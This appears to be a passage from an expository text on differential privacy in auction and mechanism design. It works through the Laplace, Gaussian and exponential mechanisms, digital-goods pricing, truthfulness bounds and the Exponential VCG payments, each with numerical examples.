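The proof of privacy takes a few lines. Suppose the seller publishes the number r. Dividing the density of r under x by its density under x′ gives

exp[(|r − f(x′)| − |r − f(x)|)/b].

The distance from r to f(x′) exceeds the distance from r to f(x) by at most the gap between f(x) and f(x′), which is at most Δ. The ratio is therefore at most e^(Δ/b) = e^ε. This bound holds for every r, so it also holds for every set of published numbers.

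The noise exceeds a size t with probability e^(−t/b). With probability 1 − β, the error is therefore at most (Δ/ε) ln(1/β).

Suppose 412 of 1,000 bidders would pay at least 0.50, and the seller publishes this count at ε = 0.1. The Laplace noise has scale 1/0.1 = 10, so with 95% probability the published count is within 10 × ln 20, or about 30, of the true count. That is 7% of 412. If the sale were a hundred times larger, the bound would still be about 30, or 0.07% of the count.

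The noise also defeats the differencing attack on exact counts. If the auction house deletes one firm's record and publishes a fresh noisy count, the exact counts differ by at most 1, while the noise in the difference between the published counts has a standard deviation of 20. The two published counts have a combined privacy loss of ε = 0.2.

A noisy count can be negative or fractional. Fioretto, Van Hentenryck and Ziani (2024), in *Differential Privacy Overview and Fundamental Techniques*, recommend setting negative counts to zero and rounding the rest. By the post-processing property, this does not weaken the privacy guarantee. Computers can only approximate the ideal noise, and careless code can break the guarantee.

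A seller who wants to set a price needs more than one count. Suppose the seller publishes the number of willing buyers at each of ten prices, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. For a list of counts, the Laplace mechanism's sensitivity Δ is the largest total change one bidder can cause across the list. Raising a bid from 0 to 1 adds 1 to all ten counts, so Δ = 10. At ε = 0.1, the noise scale is Δ/ε = 100, and the noise added to each count has a standard deviation of about 141.

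The seller can reduce the noise by instead counting how many bids fall in each band between one price and the next. A changed bid leaves one band and enters another, so Δ = 2, and the noise in each band's count has a scale of 20 and a standard deviation of 28. Adding up the bands above a price gives the number of willing buyers at that price, again without weakening the privacy guarantee. Even at the lowest price, where the count adds up ten noisy bands, the standard deviation is only 89.

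### Gaussian noise

The Gaussian mechanism draws its noise from a bell curve with standard deviation

σ = Δ₂ √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε.

Here Δ₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which equals Δ for a single number. This formula gives (ε,δ)-differential privacy, and the standard proof requires both ε and δ to lie strictly between 0 and 1.

Bell-curve noise can't satisfy the pure guarantee. Suppose f(x) is larger than f(x′) by Δ, and the noise under x is z. The log of the ratio of the two densities is then (2zΔ + Δ²)/2σ², which grows without limit as z grows. With Laplace noise, the same log never exceeds ε. The slack δ covers the rare large values of z. For one count at ε = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the formula gives σ = 53, and the log passes 0.1 only when z exceeds about 280. The chance of that is less than one in ten million, well below the δ the seller allowed, so the formula gives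 a larger σ than necessary.

Balle and Wang (2018), in *Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy*, found that this waste gets worse as ε approaches 0. They also proved that the formula can't hold for all large ε. For small δ, σ must be at least Δ₂/√(2ε), and a formula that shrinks in proportion to 1/ε eventually falls below this. They replaced it with an exact condition,

Φ(Δ₂/2σ − εσ/Δ₂) − e^ε Φ(−Δ₂/2σ − εσ/Δ₂) ≤ δ,

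where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable is at most t. The mechanism is (ε,δ)-differentially private exactly when this holds, for any ε. A computer can search for the smallest σ that satisfies it. In Balle and Wang's experiments, this removed at least a third of the variance.

For the single count above, the exact condition lowers σ from 53 to about 36. The Laplace mechanism is still better, with a standard deviation of 14 and no δ. Gaussian noise can be better when one person can change many numbers, because Δ₂ grows more slowly than the sum of the changes. If one bidder can change ten counts by 1 each, Δ₂ is √10, or 3.16, while the sum is 10. The standard deviation per count is then 141 with Laplace noise, 168 with the classical Gaussian formula and about 115 with the exact condition.

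### Why noise on the price fails

Adding noise directly to the best price can lose most of the revenue. Suppose four bidders offer 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 and 3.01 for copies of a good that costs nothing to produce. The best price is 1.00, which sells four copies and earns 4.00, while a price of 1.01 sells one copy and earns 1.01. Symmetric noise raises the price half the time, and even the smallest increase loses three of the four buyers. Revenue also drops sharply just above the highest bid, since a price of 3.01 earns 3.01 and a price of 3.02 earns nothing.

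Adding noise to the bids instead of the price causes the same problem. In an example from Fioretto and colleagues, the bids are 1.00, 1.01 and 3.01, and the best price is 3.01. If noise raises the highest bid to 3.02 and the seller charges that price, nobody buys.

The noise would also have to be very large, because changing one bid can greatly change the best price. If one of the three bidders at 1.00 drops to 0.50, a price of 1.00 earns only 3.00, and the best price rises from 1.00 to 3.01. The sensitivity of the best price is therefore at least 2.01, and at ε = 0.1 the Laplace scale would be at least 20, several times the highest bid.

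Even with many bidders, a single bid can greatly change the price that maximises revenue. Suppose 100 bidders bid 1 and 900 bid 0.1. Prices of 1 and 0.1 both earn 100. If the seller breaks ties in favour of the higher price, one bidder who lowers their bid from 1 to 0.1 moves the price from 1 to 0.1. The revenue at each fixed price is much more stable, since one bidder can change the revenue at a price p by at most p.

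### The exponential mechanism

McSherry and Talwar (2007), in *Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy*, developed a method for problems of this kind, where one participant can greatly alter the best choice and a near miss can be worthless. Their exponential mechanism gives each possible outcome a score and picks an outcome at random, with much higher probability for high scores. Let R be the set of possible outcomes and q(x, r) the score of outcome r when the bids are x. The mechanism picks r with probability

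Pr[r] = exp(ε q(x, r)/2Δ) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum of exp(ε q(x, s)/2Δ) over all outcomes s in R, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Here Δ is the sensitivity of the score, meaning the most that one bid can change the score of any single outcome.

To prove privacy, divide the probability of r under x by its probability under x′:

exp[ε(q(x, r) − q(x′, r))/2Δ] × Z(x′)/Z(x).

The two scores differ by at most Δ, so the exponential is at most e^(ε/2). For the same reason, each term in Z(x′) is at most e^(ε/2) times the matching term in Z(x), so the second factor, Z(x′)/Z(x), is also at most e^(ε/2). Their product is at most e^ε.

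The accuracy bound comes from comparing bad outcomes with the best one. Let OPT be the highest score. An outcome that falls short by t or more has a weight of at most exp(ε(OPT − t)/2Δ), and there are at most |R| such outcomes. The best outcome alone has a weight of exp(ε OPT/2Δ). The chance of falling short by t or more is therefore at most |R| e^(−εt/2Δ). Setting this equal to a chosen failure probability β gives

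t = (2Δ/ε) ln(|R|/β).

With probability at least 1 − β, the chosen outcome's score is within this bound of the best score. The bound depends on the number of possible outcomes only through its logarithm, so squaring the number of candidate prices less than doubles the bound.

In the four-bidder example, let the candidate prices be 1.00, 1.01, 3.01 and 3.02, with revenue as the score. One bidder can change the revenue at a price by at most that price, so Δ = 3.02. At ε = 0.1 the mechanism picks 1.00 with probability 25.8%, barely above the 25% from choosing uniformly at random. With 3,000 bidders at 1.00 and 1,000 at 3.01 instead, the chance that it picks any price other than 1.00 is less than one in ten million. The price 1.01 is close to 1.00 but earns 2,990 less, and the mechanism chooses based only on revenue.

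### A digital-goods auction

McSherry and Talwar's main application is an auction of digital goods, such as software or films, where the seller has unlimited copies and an extra copy costs nothing. Each of n bidders wants one copy and has a value between 0 and 1. The seller collects bids, uses the exponential mechanism to pick one price p from a list, and sells a copy at p to everyone who bid at least p. The score of a price is its revenue,

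q(v, p) = p × (number of bidders with a value of at least p).

Changing one bid adds or removes at most one sale at any given price, and no price exceeds 1, so revenue at that price changes by at most Δ = 1. Choosing the price with noise scaled to Δ makes it differentially private in the bids, though the list of buyers is not. The auction is also approximately truthful because each bidder has little influence on the price.

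The benchmark is the revenue from the best single price for the bids received. *Intro to Differential Privacy for Game Theorists, and Digital Goods Auctions* (Roth, 2014) defends this choice on the grounds that if bidders' values are independent draws from the same known distribution, the revenue-maximizing auction charges every winner one fixed price. A seller who comes close to the best single price for any set of bids therefore does nearly as well as that auction without knowing the distribution.

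Take ten candidate prices, 0.1 to 1 in steps of 0.1, with ε = 0.1 and β = 0.05. The accuracy bound is

(2/0.1) × ln(10/0.05) = 20 × ln 200 ≈ 106.

With 95% probability, revenue is at most 106 below what the best candidate price would earn, whatever the number of bidders. If the values of n bidders are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the revenue at price p is about np(1 − p), and the best price is 0.5. The exact probabilities can also be calculated in this case.

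| Bidders | Best revenue | Shortfall limit, 95% probability | Chance of picking 0.5 | Average shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2,500 | 106 (4%) | 98.7% | 1.3 (0.05%) |
| 1,000 | 250 | 106 (42%) | 39.9% | 10.0 (4%) |
| 100 | 25 | no guarantee | 14.3% | 5.9 (24%) |

With 100 bidders, the limit on lost revenue exceeds the best possible revenue, so it guarantees nothing. The mechanism does somewhat better than choosing one of the ten prices at random, which would lose 8.5 on average.

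With more bidders, the actual losses are far below the limit, because the limit has to hold for every possible set of bids. Here the prices closest to 0.5 earn nearly as much as 0.5, so picking one of them loses little revenue. With 1,000 bidders, the mechanism picks 0.4 or 0.6 almost half the time, but either price earns only 10 less than 0.5.

A single bid has little influence even when the choice of price is fairly accurate. Suppose one of 1,000 bidders raises a bid from 0.45 to 0.55. Revenue at a price of 0.5 rises by 0.5, and the chance of choosing that price rises from 39.9% to 40.5%.

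A seller with few bidders can accept weaker privacy. At ε = 1, the limit for 1,000 bidders is 10.6, again 4% of the best revenue. For evenly spread values, this percentage depends on the product of ε and the number of bidders, so a seller with ten times as many bidders could use an ε ten times smaller at the same percentage.

If the list of prices runs up to $50 instead of $1, Δ is $50 and the limit becomes about $5,300. Δ depends only on the highest candidate price. A bidder who offers a million dollars still buys one copy at the posted price, so the seller doesn't need to cap the bids. However, the seller must fix the list before seeing the bids, because a list that ended at the highest bid would reveal that bid.

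### Choosing the price grid

The limit of 106 is relative to the best of the ten candidate prices, which may not be the best price overall. If all 10,000 bidders have a value of 0.59, the best price, 0.59, earns 5,900, but the best candidate, 0.5, earns 5,000.

A grid with step α loses at most αn in this way, because if the best price is rounded down to the nearest candidate, everyone who would have bought still buys and pays at most α less. A finer grid reduces this loss but lengthens the list of candidates, which increases the loss from privacy. For 10,000 bidders at ε = 0.1 and β = 0.05, the worst-case losses are as follows.

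| Candidate prices | Step α | Loss from the grid | Loss from privacy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 1,000 | 106 | 1,106 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 100 | 152 | 252 |
| 500 | 0.002 | 20 | 184 | 204 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 1 | 244 | 245 |

Setting the derivative of the total loss to zero gives the best step, α = 2/(εn), which gives 500 prices here. The exact choice matters little, since the total loss changes by only about a fifth between 500 and 10,000 prices. Roth uses the simpler rule α = 1/n. With that rule, the loss from the grid is at most 1, and the total loss is of order (log n)/ε.

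McSherry and Talwar's own theorem needs no grid. Avigad (2008), in a talk on their paper, gives it in a more general setting in which a bidder may buy several units, as long as the total spent is at most 1 at any price. Choosing from all prices between 0 and 1 with density proportional to exp(ε q(v, p)) gives 2ε-differential privacy and an average revenue of at least

OPT − (3/ε) ln(e + ε² OPT m),

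where m is the number of units sold at the best price. To match the guarantee of 0.1 used above, ε in this formula has to be 0.05. For 10,000 evenly spread bidders, OPT is 2,500 and m is 5,000, so the formula allows a loss of about 621, or 25% of the best revenue. The grid of 500 prices gives a much better limit for the same privacy.

A fixed grid of prices works when selling to buyers because a slightly lower price never loses a buyer, but it can fail when the price has to suit both a seller and a buyer. *Private Learning in Bilateral Trade* (Di Gregorio, Fusco et al., 2026) studies a broker who learns from past data how to match the two. Suppose that in half of the pairs the seller's value is 0 and the buyer's is 0.437, and in the other half the seller's value is 0.437 and the buyer's is 1. A price of exactly 0.437 lets every pair trade, with an average gain of 0.5. At 0.43 only the first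 half trade, for an average gain of 0.22, and at 0.44 only the second half trade, for 0.28. A grid that misses 0.437 therefore loses almost half of the gain, but a price of exactly 0.437 reveals the data.

Di Gregorio and colleagues prove that, for general distributions, no differentially private method can reliably learn a nearly optimal rule for such trades. If the values are not too concentrated around particular numbers, a fixed grid works again. They choose from it using the exponential mechanism, a 2007 method still used in research on private pricing.

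### Later improvements

Later work has reduced the loss of order (log n)/ε by constant factors. One saving comes from removing the 2 in exp(εq/(2Δ)). The general proof needs the 2 because a changed input might raise one outcome's score and lower another's. *Easy Differentially Private Linear Regression* (2022) states that the mechanism can use exp(εq/Δ) and keep the same ε if the scores are monotonic, meaning that adding a person's data never lowers any of them.

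For revenue in the digital-goods auction, the 2 can be dropped even when one bid replaces another, because a higher bid can raise the revenue at a given price but never lower it. In the proof, if the score of the chosen price rises, Z cannot fall, so the two factors cannot both increase the ratio, and it stays within e^ε.

*Optimal Differential Privacy Composition for Exponential Mechanisms and the Cost of Adaptivity* (2019) covers both cases with one formula. It replaces 2Δ with the range of the score, which is the largest change that altering one input can make to the difference between two outcomes' scores. The range is 1 for the revenue from one-copy buyers, while 2Δ is 2.

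This halves the limit for ten prices from 106 to 53. With 1,000 evenly spread bidders, the average shortfall falls from 10 to 5. The reduction isn't guaranteed when bidders may want several units, because a bidder who changes their report could buy more units at low prices and fewer at high ones.

Another improvement, from McKenna and Sheldon's *Permute-and-Flip* (2020), replaces the exponential mechanism itself. The seller goes through the candidate prices in random order and tosses a biased coin for each. The coin lands heads with probability exp(ε(q − q*)/2Δ), where q is the price's revenue and q* is the highest revenue of any candidate. The seller posts the first price whose coin lands heads. The coin for the highest-revenue price always lands heads, so the process always ends. *The Permute-and-Flip Mechanism is Identical to Report-Noisy-Max with Exponential Noise* (2021) proves that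 the seller would choose each price with the same probability by adding one-sided exponential noise to each price's revenue and posting the price with the highest total.

The exponential mechanism is equivalent to the same coin-tossing procedure, except that a rejected price goes back into the pool and can come up again. Removing rejected prices helps because they tend to be bad ones. McKenna and Sheldon prove that permute-and-flip satisfies the same ε and that its average shortfall is never larger than the exponential mechanism's, and they found cases where it is close to half as large. In the example with 1,000 bidders, using the standard exponent for both, the average shortfall falls from 10.0 to 8.5.

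They also show that the logarithm in the general bound reflects a real loss under both methods. The worst case occurs when one candidate is best and all the others are equally far behind. Suppose there are ten prices, ε = 0.1, and nine of the prices earn 46 less than the best one. The exponential mechanism then loses 22 on average and permute-and-flip loses 16, compared with a general bound of 46 on the average loss. For any number of candidates, this bound is at most four times the true worst case.

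Pai and Roth compare the loss of order (log n)/ε with the loss of order √n from an exactly truthful 2005 mechanism. In 2014, Roth still called the 2005 mechanism the best exactly truthful one known for this auction. *Approximately Optimal Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy* (2010) uses a private mechanism to obtain truthful reporting in equilibrium, but its loss is larger than that of the 2005 mechanism. For a grid with step 1/m, the loss per buyer is of order √((m²/n) ln(n/m)), compared with 1/√n for the 2005 mechanism.

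For a fixed ε, the private mechanism's loss grows far more slowly than √n, but the advantage appears only in large markets. At ε = 0.1 and n = 10,000, (ln n)/ε is 92 and √n is 100. These figures don't show which mechanism earns more, because both expressions leave out constant factors. With a million bidders, (ln n)/ε is 138 and √n is 1,000.

The choice of ε can also cancel the advantage. Pai and Roth suggest ε = 1/log n, for which the loss is of order (log n)² and the incentive to misreport vanishes as the market grows. In his notes, Roth suggests ε = 1/√n for markets where revenue grows in proportion to n. The loss is then of order √n log n, which is still a vanishing share of revenue but more than the exactly truthful mechanism loses. A seller who cares only about revenue and honest bids would then have no reason to prefer the private mechanism. A seller who wants to protect the bids might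 still prefer it, since exact truthfulness doesn't limit what the prices reveal.

### Different prices for different groups

McSherry and Talwar extend the method to attribute auctions, in which the seller knows something about each bidder, such as age or income, and can charge different groups different prices. An outcome is now a way of dividing the bidders into k groups, together with a price for each group. Each bidder belongs to one group and buys at most one copy, so the sensitivity of total revenue is still 1. Avigad gives the general result as an average revenue of at least

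OPT_k − (3/ε) ln(e + ε^(k+1) OPT_k SEG_k m^k),

where OPT_k is the best revenue with k groups and SEG_k is the number of divisions the seller allows.

With a grid of ten prices and k groups of bidders, there are SEG_k × 10^k possible outcomes, where SEG_k is the number of allowed ways to divide the bidders. At ε = 0.1, the choice of prices adds 20 × ln 10, or about 46, to the limit on the shortfall for each additional group, and the choice of division adds 20 × ln SEG_k in total.

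Suppose 5,000 students have values spread evenly between 0 and 0.4, and 5,000 other bidders have values spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best single price on the grid is 0.3, which earns 1,425. Charging students 0.2 and everyone else 0.5 earns 1,750. The second price adds 325 to the best revenue and 46 to the limit on the shortfall, so it is worth having. With a tenth as many bidders, it would add only 32.5 to the best revenue but still add 46 to the limit, so a single price would have the better guarantee.

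When the groups are fixed in advance, the seller can run the mechanism separately for each group, at the same ε, instead of listing every combination of prices. The probabilities are the same either way, because total revenue is the sum of the groups' revenues and so the exponential weight of a combination is the product of one weight per group. The ε values don't add up across groups, because each bid affects only its own group's price.

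## Keeping truthful bidding in a bidder's interest

Differential privacy limits how much one bid can change the outcome, so it also limits what a bidder can gain by lying. Suppose a bidder's utility u lies between 0 and 1 for every outcome. By the expected-value form of the definition, switching from the truth to a lie multiplies the expected value of u by at most e^ε. Therefore

gain from lying ≤ (e^ε − 1) × (expected utility from the truth) ≤ e^ε − 1.

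McSherry and Talwar concluded, in the paper that introduced the exponential mechanism, that every differentially private mechanism is approximately truthful, whatever the other bidders report. At ε = 0.1, a bidder whose utility ranges from 0 to 1 can raise their expected utility by at most 0.105 by lying. The bidder may care about resale profits or a rival's losses as well as the price, provided these depend only on the outcome that the guarantee covers.

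The range from 0 to 1 is only a choice of units. If a bidder's result can be anything from a loss of $20 to a gain of $30, the range is $50 and the bidder gains at most 50 × 0.105, or about $5.26, by lying. Possible losses don't affect this limit, because adding a constant to every utility leaves the gain from lying unchanged.

The simple bound is about twice the largest possible gain. A lie helps most when the bidder values some outcomes at 1 and all others at 0. Let q be the probability of an outcome worth 1 if the bidder tells the truth, and p the probability if the bidder lies. Differential privacy requires p ≤ e^ε q and 1 − q ≤ e^ε(1 − p). The gain, p − q, is largest when both hold with equality, and then equals (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1). At ε = 0.1, such a lie raises the probability from 47.5% to 52.5%, a gain of 0.05.

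The gain from lying is usually far smaller in a large market. In the earlier auction of digital goods with 1,000 evenly spread values, ten candidate prices and ε = 0.1, a bidder with a value of 1 who bids 0 but may still buy at the posted price lowers the average price by only about 0.0005.

### Rings of bidders and reused bids

If k bidders coordinate their lies, the group property replaces ε with kε, so each member gains at most e^(kε) − 1. At ε = 0.1, this limit is 0.22 for two bidders and 0.65 for five. For seven or more, it exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing, though the sharper formula still limits each member's gain to 0.46 in a group of ten.

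The ring's members might also pay one another. Avigad accounts for this by applying the bound to the sum of the members' utilities. Side payments between members don't change this sum, so the ring's total can still grow by a factor of at most e^(kε).

Exactly truthful auctions generally don't limit how much bidders can gain by colluding. In a second-price auction with values of 10, 8 and 3, honest bidding gives the top two bidders a combined gain of 2. If the second bidder lowers their bid to 3, the winner pays 3 instead of 8, and the pair can share a gain of 7. Under a differentially private mechanism with ε = 0.1, two colluding bidders could raise their combined utility by at most 22%.

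Pai and Roth point out a similar advantage when a seller uses the same bids twice. A second-price auction is truthful on its own, but may not be if the seller also uses the bids to set next year's reserve. A bidder with a value of 10 and a rival at 8 would then do better to bid 8.01, which wins at the same price and hides the bidder's willingness to pay 10. If two differentially private mechanisms each use the bids with ε = 0.1, together they are differentially private with ε = 0.2. A bidder can then gain at most 0.22 by lying, if total utility from the two mechanisms is scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

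### When every bid is nearly optimal

The argument so far shows that a bidder has little to gain by switching from any report to any other, whether or not either is honest. In *Approximately Optimal Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy*, Nissim, Smorodinsky and Tennenholtz object that honesty then has no special advantage, since every report is approximately optimal.

They also show that lying can be better than telling the truth, whatever the others do. In a numerical version of their example, 1,000 buyers each have a value of 0.6 or 1.1, and the seller uses the exponential mechanism at ε = 0.1 to choose between prices of 0.5 and 1. Buyers see the price and then decide whether to buy. A buyer with a value of 1.1 who reports 0.6 reduces the revenue the seller expects at a price of 1 but not at 0.5, so the lie always makes the lower price more likely.

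One buyer gains at most 0.006 by lying. But if all 1,000 buyers have the high value and all lie, the seller almost certainly posts a price of 0.5 and earns 500 instead of 1,000. The bound on individual gains still holds, but it doesn't prevent this loss because no buyer has a reason to be honest.

Making bids binding addresses much of this objection. Bids are already binding in the digital-goods auction, where everyone who bid at least the chosen price must buy and nobody else can. Overstating a value can then force a bidder to buy at a loss, while understating it can keep them from buying something they wanted at that price.

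Roth proves that truth remains approximately optimal under this change. Let t be a bidder's true value, t′ a false report and u(p, t) the bidder's utility when the price is p and the seller treats the bid as t. Then

E[u(p, t) | report t] ≥ e^−ε E[u(p, t) | report t′] ≥ e^−ε E[u(p, t′) | report t′].

A bidder can gain little by lying, because their report barely changes the distribution of prices and, at any fixed price, they do best if the seller acts on their true value. Lying can also leave them much worse off, since the seller would then act on a false value.

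In the two-price example, binding bids remove the incentive to lie. Let P be the chance of a price of 1 when a high-value buyer is honest. The buyer gains 0.6 at the low price and 0.1 at the high one, for an average of 0.6 − 0.5P. A lie reduces P by at most 4.9% of its value, but the liar gets nothing when the price is 1, so the average gain falls to at most 0.6 − 0.57P. Honesty is therefore strictly better whatever the others report. If the high value were 1.01 instead of 1.1, the buyer would gain only 0.01 at a price of 1, and lying could still be profitable.

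Some lies are also slightly profitable in the auction with 1,000 bidders and ten prices. A bidder with a value of 0.65 who bids 0.55 loses about 0.011, mostly by missing out when the price is 0.6. But a bidder with a value of exactly 0.6 gains nothing from buying at 0.6, and so loses nothing by missing out at that price. Bidding 0.55 makes that price slightly less likely and gains this bidder about 0.0008.

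Bidders may well ignore gains of this size. Leung and Lui (2012), in *Bayesian Mechanism Design with Efficiency, Privacy, and Approximate Truthfulness*, argue that telling the truth is simple while working out a profitable lie takes effort, and that people may feel bad about lying. They also recognize that an approximate equilibrium is fragile if each person's honesty depends on everyone else's, so they look for mechanisms in which honesty stays nearly optimal even when several others deviate or collude. Differential privacy automatically keeps honesty nearly optimal when others deviate, because its bound holds whatever they report.

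Leung and Lui also suggest checking a few participants' reports at random. This can make honesty exactly optimal when the reports concern facts that can be verified, such as income, age or address. If a liar can gain at most 0.105 and faces a fine of 10, checking just over 1% of participants is enough. A seller can rarely verify what a painting is worth to a bidder, so auctions usually need another method.

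### A lottery that punishes lies

Nissim and colleagues obtain exact truthfulness without payments by mixing two mechanisms. With probability 1 − q, the designer runs the exponential mechanism and people respond to the outcome as they like. With probability q, the designer ignores the reports, picks an outcome at random, and makes each person respond in the way that would be best if their report were true. For a posted price, this means drawing a random price, requiring everyone who bid above it to buy, and not letting anyone who bid below it buy.

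Nobody can influence the random outcome, so in the second branch a lie can only hurt. Two numbers determine how much. The gap γ is the least that any lie costs at the outcome where it costs most. The number p̃ is the smallest probability with which the random draw picks any of the outcomes needed to expose lies. A lie then costs at least p̃γ on average in the punishing branch, while it gains at most 2ε in the other, since e^ε − 1 ≤ 2ε for ε up to 1. Honesty is best if

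q p̃ γ ≥ 2ε.

When each person's best response to an outcome depends only on their own information, reporting truthfully is strictly better than lying, whatever others report. When that best response also depends on what others know, reporting truthfully is best as long as the others do too.

Suppose a seller has ten prices, 0.1 to 1, and values fall halfway between them. A buyer with a value of 0.55 who reports 0.45 is penalized only if the random price is 0.5, and then misses a gain of 0.05. Here p̃ = 0.1 and γ = 0.05, so q must be at least 400ε. At ε = 0.1, q would have to exceed 1, which is impossible. At ε = 0.0001, the seller can use q = 4%, but the general bound on revenue lost in the private branch is then about 106,000. With evenly spread values, the seller needs more than 10 million buyers for that bound to fall to 4% of the best revenue. The condition on q is stricter than necessary,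 because 2ε is about four times the largest possible gain from misreporting, but the market would still have to be very large.

Both branches are necessary. Suppose 1,000 buyers each have a value of 1.1. The possible values are 0.001 and 1.1, and the possible prices are 0.001 and 1. A seller who always computes the best price, without privacy, picks 1 as soon as one buyer reports 1.1. If everyone reports 0.001, they all buy at 0.001 and gain 1.099. Any buyer who instead reports truthfully raises the price to 1 and gains only 0.1. Holding buyers to their bids doesn't change this, so the lie remains an equilibrium. Privacy removes the problem by preventing one report from moving the price so far.

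The choice of ε now involves a trade-off. A larger ε makes the exponential mechanism more accurate but requires more frequent punishment, when the outcome ignores what people want. Let the designer's goal be an average over n people, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and let one person change it by at most d/n. With the best balance, Nissim and colleagues prove that the expected loss is at most

6 √(d/(p̃γn)) × √(ln(n p̃ γ |S|/2d)),

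where |S| is the number of possible outcomes and n is sufficiently large. If everything except n stays fixed, the loss per person shrinks in proportion to √(ln n / n).

Their facility-location example shows how much the design of the punishment matters. Residents live at 11 evenly spaced points on a road of length 1, and a city wants to place two hospitals to keep the average trip short. Each resident reports a location and might lie to bring a hospital closer. In the punishing branch, the city ignores the reports when it picks the sites, then assigns each resident to the hospital nearest their reported location.

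If the city draws both sites at random from all 121 possible pairs, a given pair comes up less than 1% of the time. Drawing only from the ten pairs of neighbouring sites works better, because for every lie, at least one of those pairs sends the liar to a hospital farther away. For example, if a resident at 0.3 reports 0.6 and the hospitals are at 0.4 and 0.5, the lie sends them to 0.5, which is 0.1 farther away than 0.4. Restricting the draw raises p̃ from 1/121 to 1/10, while γ stays at 0.1.

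| Residents | Limit on extra distance, any two sites | Limit, neighbouring sites only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| 100 million | 0.08 | 0.03 |

For comparison, the best average trip for evenly spread residents is about 0.14. With a million residents and neighbouring sites, the formulas give ε = 0.00036 and q = 7.3%. The city would therefore have a 7.3% chance of building two hospitals next to each other at a random spot, solely to keep residents truthful.

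The method also excludes some common auction problems. The theorem does not apply to revenue from selling a single item, because that revenue depends too heavily on one bidder. If every bidder values the item at 0, the seller can earn at most 0, but changing one bidder's value to 1 raises that maximum to 1.

Huang and Kannan (2012), in *The Exponential Mechanism for Social Welfare*, remark that this conversion to exact truthfulness loses privacy. The choice of hospital sites is still private, since the random branch doesn't use the reports, but anyone who sees which hospital a resident is forced to use learns something definite about the location that resident reported. The mechanism of Nissim and colleagues even discloses all the reports when people need one another's information to choose their responses.

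### Payments that make honesty exactly optimal

Huang and Kannan keep the exponential mechanism and add payments. Their method applies to any problem in which the designer wants to maximize welfare, the sum of everyone's values for the outcome, and can charge money. Each person's value for each outcome lies between 0 and 1, so one report changes the welfare of an outcome by at most 1. If W(r) is the reported welfare of outcome r, the mechanism picks r with probability

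P(r) = exp(εW(r)/2)/Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.

The payments rely on the fact that this distribution is the exact solution to an optimization problem. Let ν be any distribution over outcomes, and let S(ν) = −Σ ν(r) ln ν(r) be its entropy. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is: it is zero when one outcome is certain and largest when all are equally likely. Among all distributions, P maximizes

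E[W] + (2/ε) S(ν).

To see why, take logarithms in the formula for P, which gives W(r) = (2/ε)[ln P(r) + ln Z]. Substituting this into the expression above turns it into

(2/ε) ln Z − (2/ε) Σ ν(r) ln(ν(r)/P(r)).

The first term doesn't depend on ν. The sum in the second term is the relative entropy of ν and P, which is zero when ν = P and positive otherwise. Physicists use the same argument to show that a gas at a fixed temperature settles into the distribution with the lowest free energy, and ε corresponds to the inverse temperature.

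As in VCG, each person pays for the value that others lose because of their presence, but Huang and Kannan count the scaled entropy as part of what the others get. Pai and Roth suggest imagining an extra participant who cares only about entropy. If W₋ᵢ is the welfare of everyone except bidder i, the payment is

(2/ε) ln Σ exp(εW₋ᵢ(r)/2) − E[W₋ᵢ] − (2/ε) S(P).

The first term is the most that the others, including the imaginary participant, could get without bidder i. The remaining terms subtract what they get when bidder i takes part.

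Bidder i's expected utility is their expected value minus this payment. That equals total expected welfare plus scaled entropy, minus a term that bidder i can't influence. If bidder i reports their true values, the mechanism maximizes the part they can influence, so honesty is exactly optimal whatever the others report. As ε grows, the entropy term vanishes and the mechanism approaches ordinary VCG, so *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls it the Exponential VCG Mechanism.

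Suppose a mechanism chooses between outcomes A and B at ε = 1. Bidder 1 values A at 1 and B at 0, while bidders 2 and 3 each value B at 0.5 and A at 0. Both outcomes have a total value of 1, so each has probability one half, and the entropy is ln 2. The first term of the payment, calculated without bidder 1, is 2 ln(1 + e^0.5), or about 1.948. With bidder 1 included, the other two expect a combined value of 0.5 and the scaled entropy is 2 ln 2, for a total of about 1.886. Bidder 1 pays the difference, about 0.062.

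The next table varies bidder 1's report for A and keeps the other two honest.

| Report for A | Chance of A | Payment | Expected utility if the true value is 0.5 | Expected utility if the true value is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37.8% | 0 | 0.189 | 0.378 |
| 0.5 | 43.8% | 0.015 | 0.204 | 0.423 |
| 1 | 50.0% | 0.062 | 0.188 | 0.438 |

Without payments, a bidder with a true value of 0.5 would report 1 and gain about 0.031 from the higher chance of A. With payments, that exaggeration raises the bidder's payment by 0.047 and leaves the bidder worse off.

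Such small payments raise little money. Bidders 2 and 3 each pay about 0.016, so the three together pay 0.093. VCG would collect 1 from the same reports, whichever way it broke the tie. Bidders pay only for the harm they do to the others, which is small because each can only slightly change the odds. The seller could raise ε to collect more. At ε = 10, bidder 1 would pay 0.36, but the reports would have much less protection.

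### Noisy payments and possible losses

The exact payments depend on everybody's reports and contain no randomness, so they can reveal the reports that the random choice of outcome protects. If bidder 2 valued B at 0.4 instead of 0.5, bidder 1 would pay 0.0621 instead of 0.0619. An observer who knew the other reports could tell the two cases apart with certainty. *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning* repeats Huang and Kannan's advice to add noise to the payments.

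The amount of noise added to the payments depends on who sees them. Each payment lies between 0 and 1, so one report can change it by at most 1. If each bidder sees only their own payment, Laplace noise with scale 1/ε is enough. If the seller publishes all n payments, one report could change all of them, so each needs noise with scale n/ε. With 1,000 bidders and ε = 0.1, the scale is 10 for hidden payments and 10,000 for published ones, although no bidder values any outcome at more than 1. The outcome and the payment also have separate privacy losses, which add up for a bidder who sees both.

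The noise averages zero, so honest bidding remains exactly optimal for bidders who care only about average results. Individual rationality also holds on average. A bidder who reports zero for every outcome pays zero on average, so they can't expect to lose, and an honest report does at least as well.

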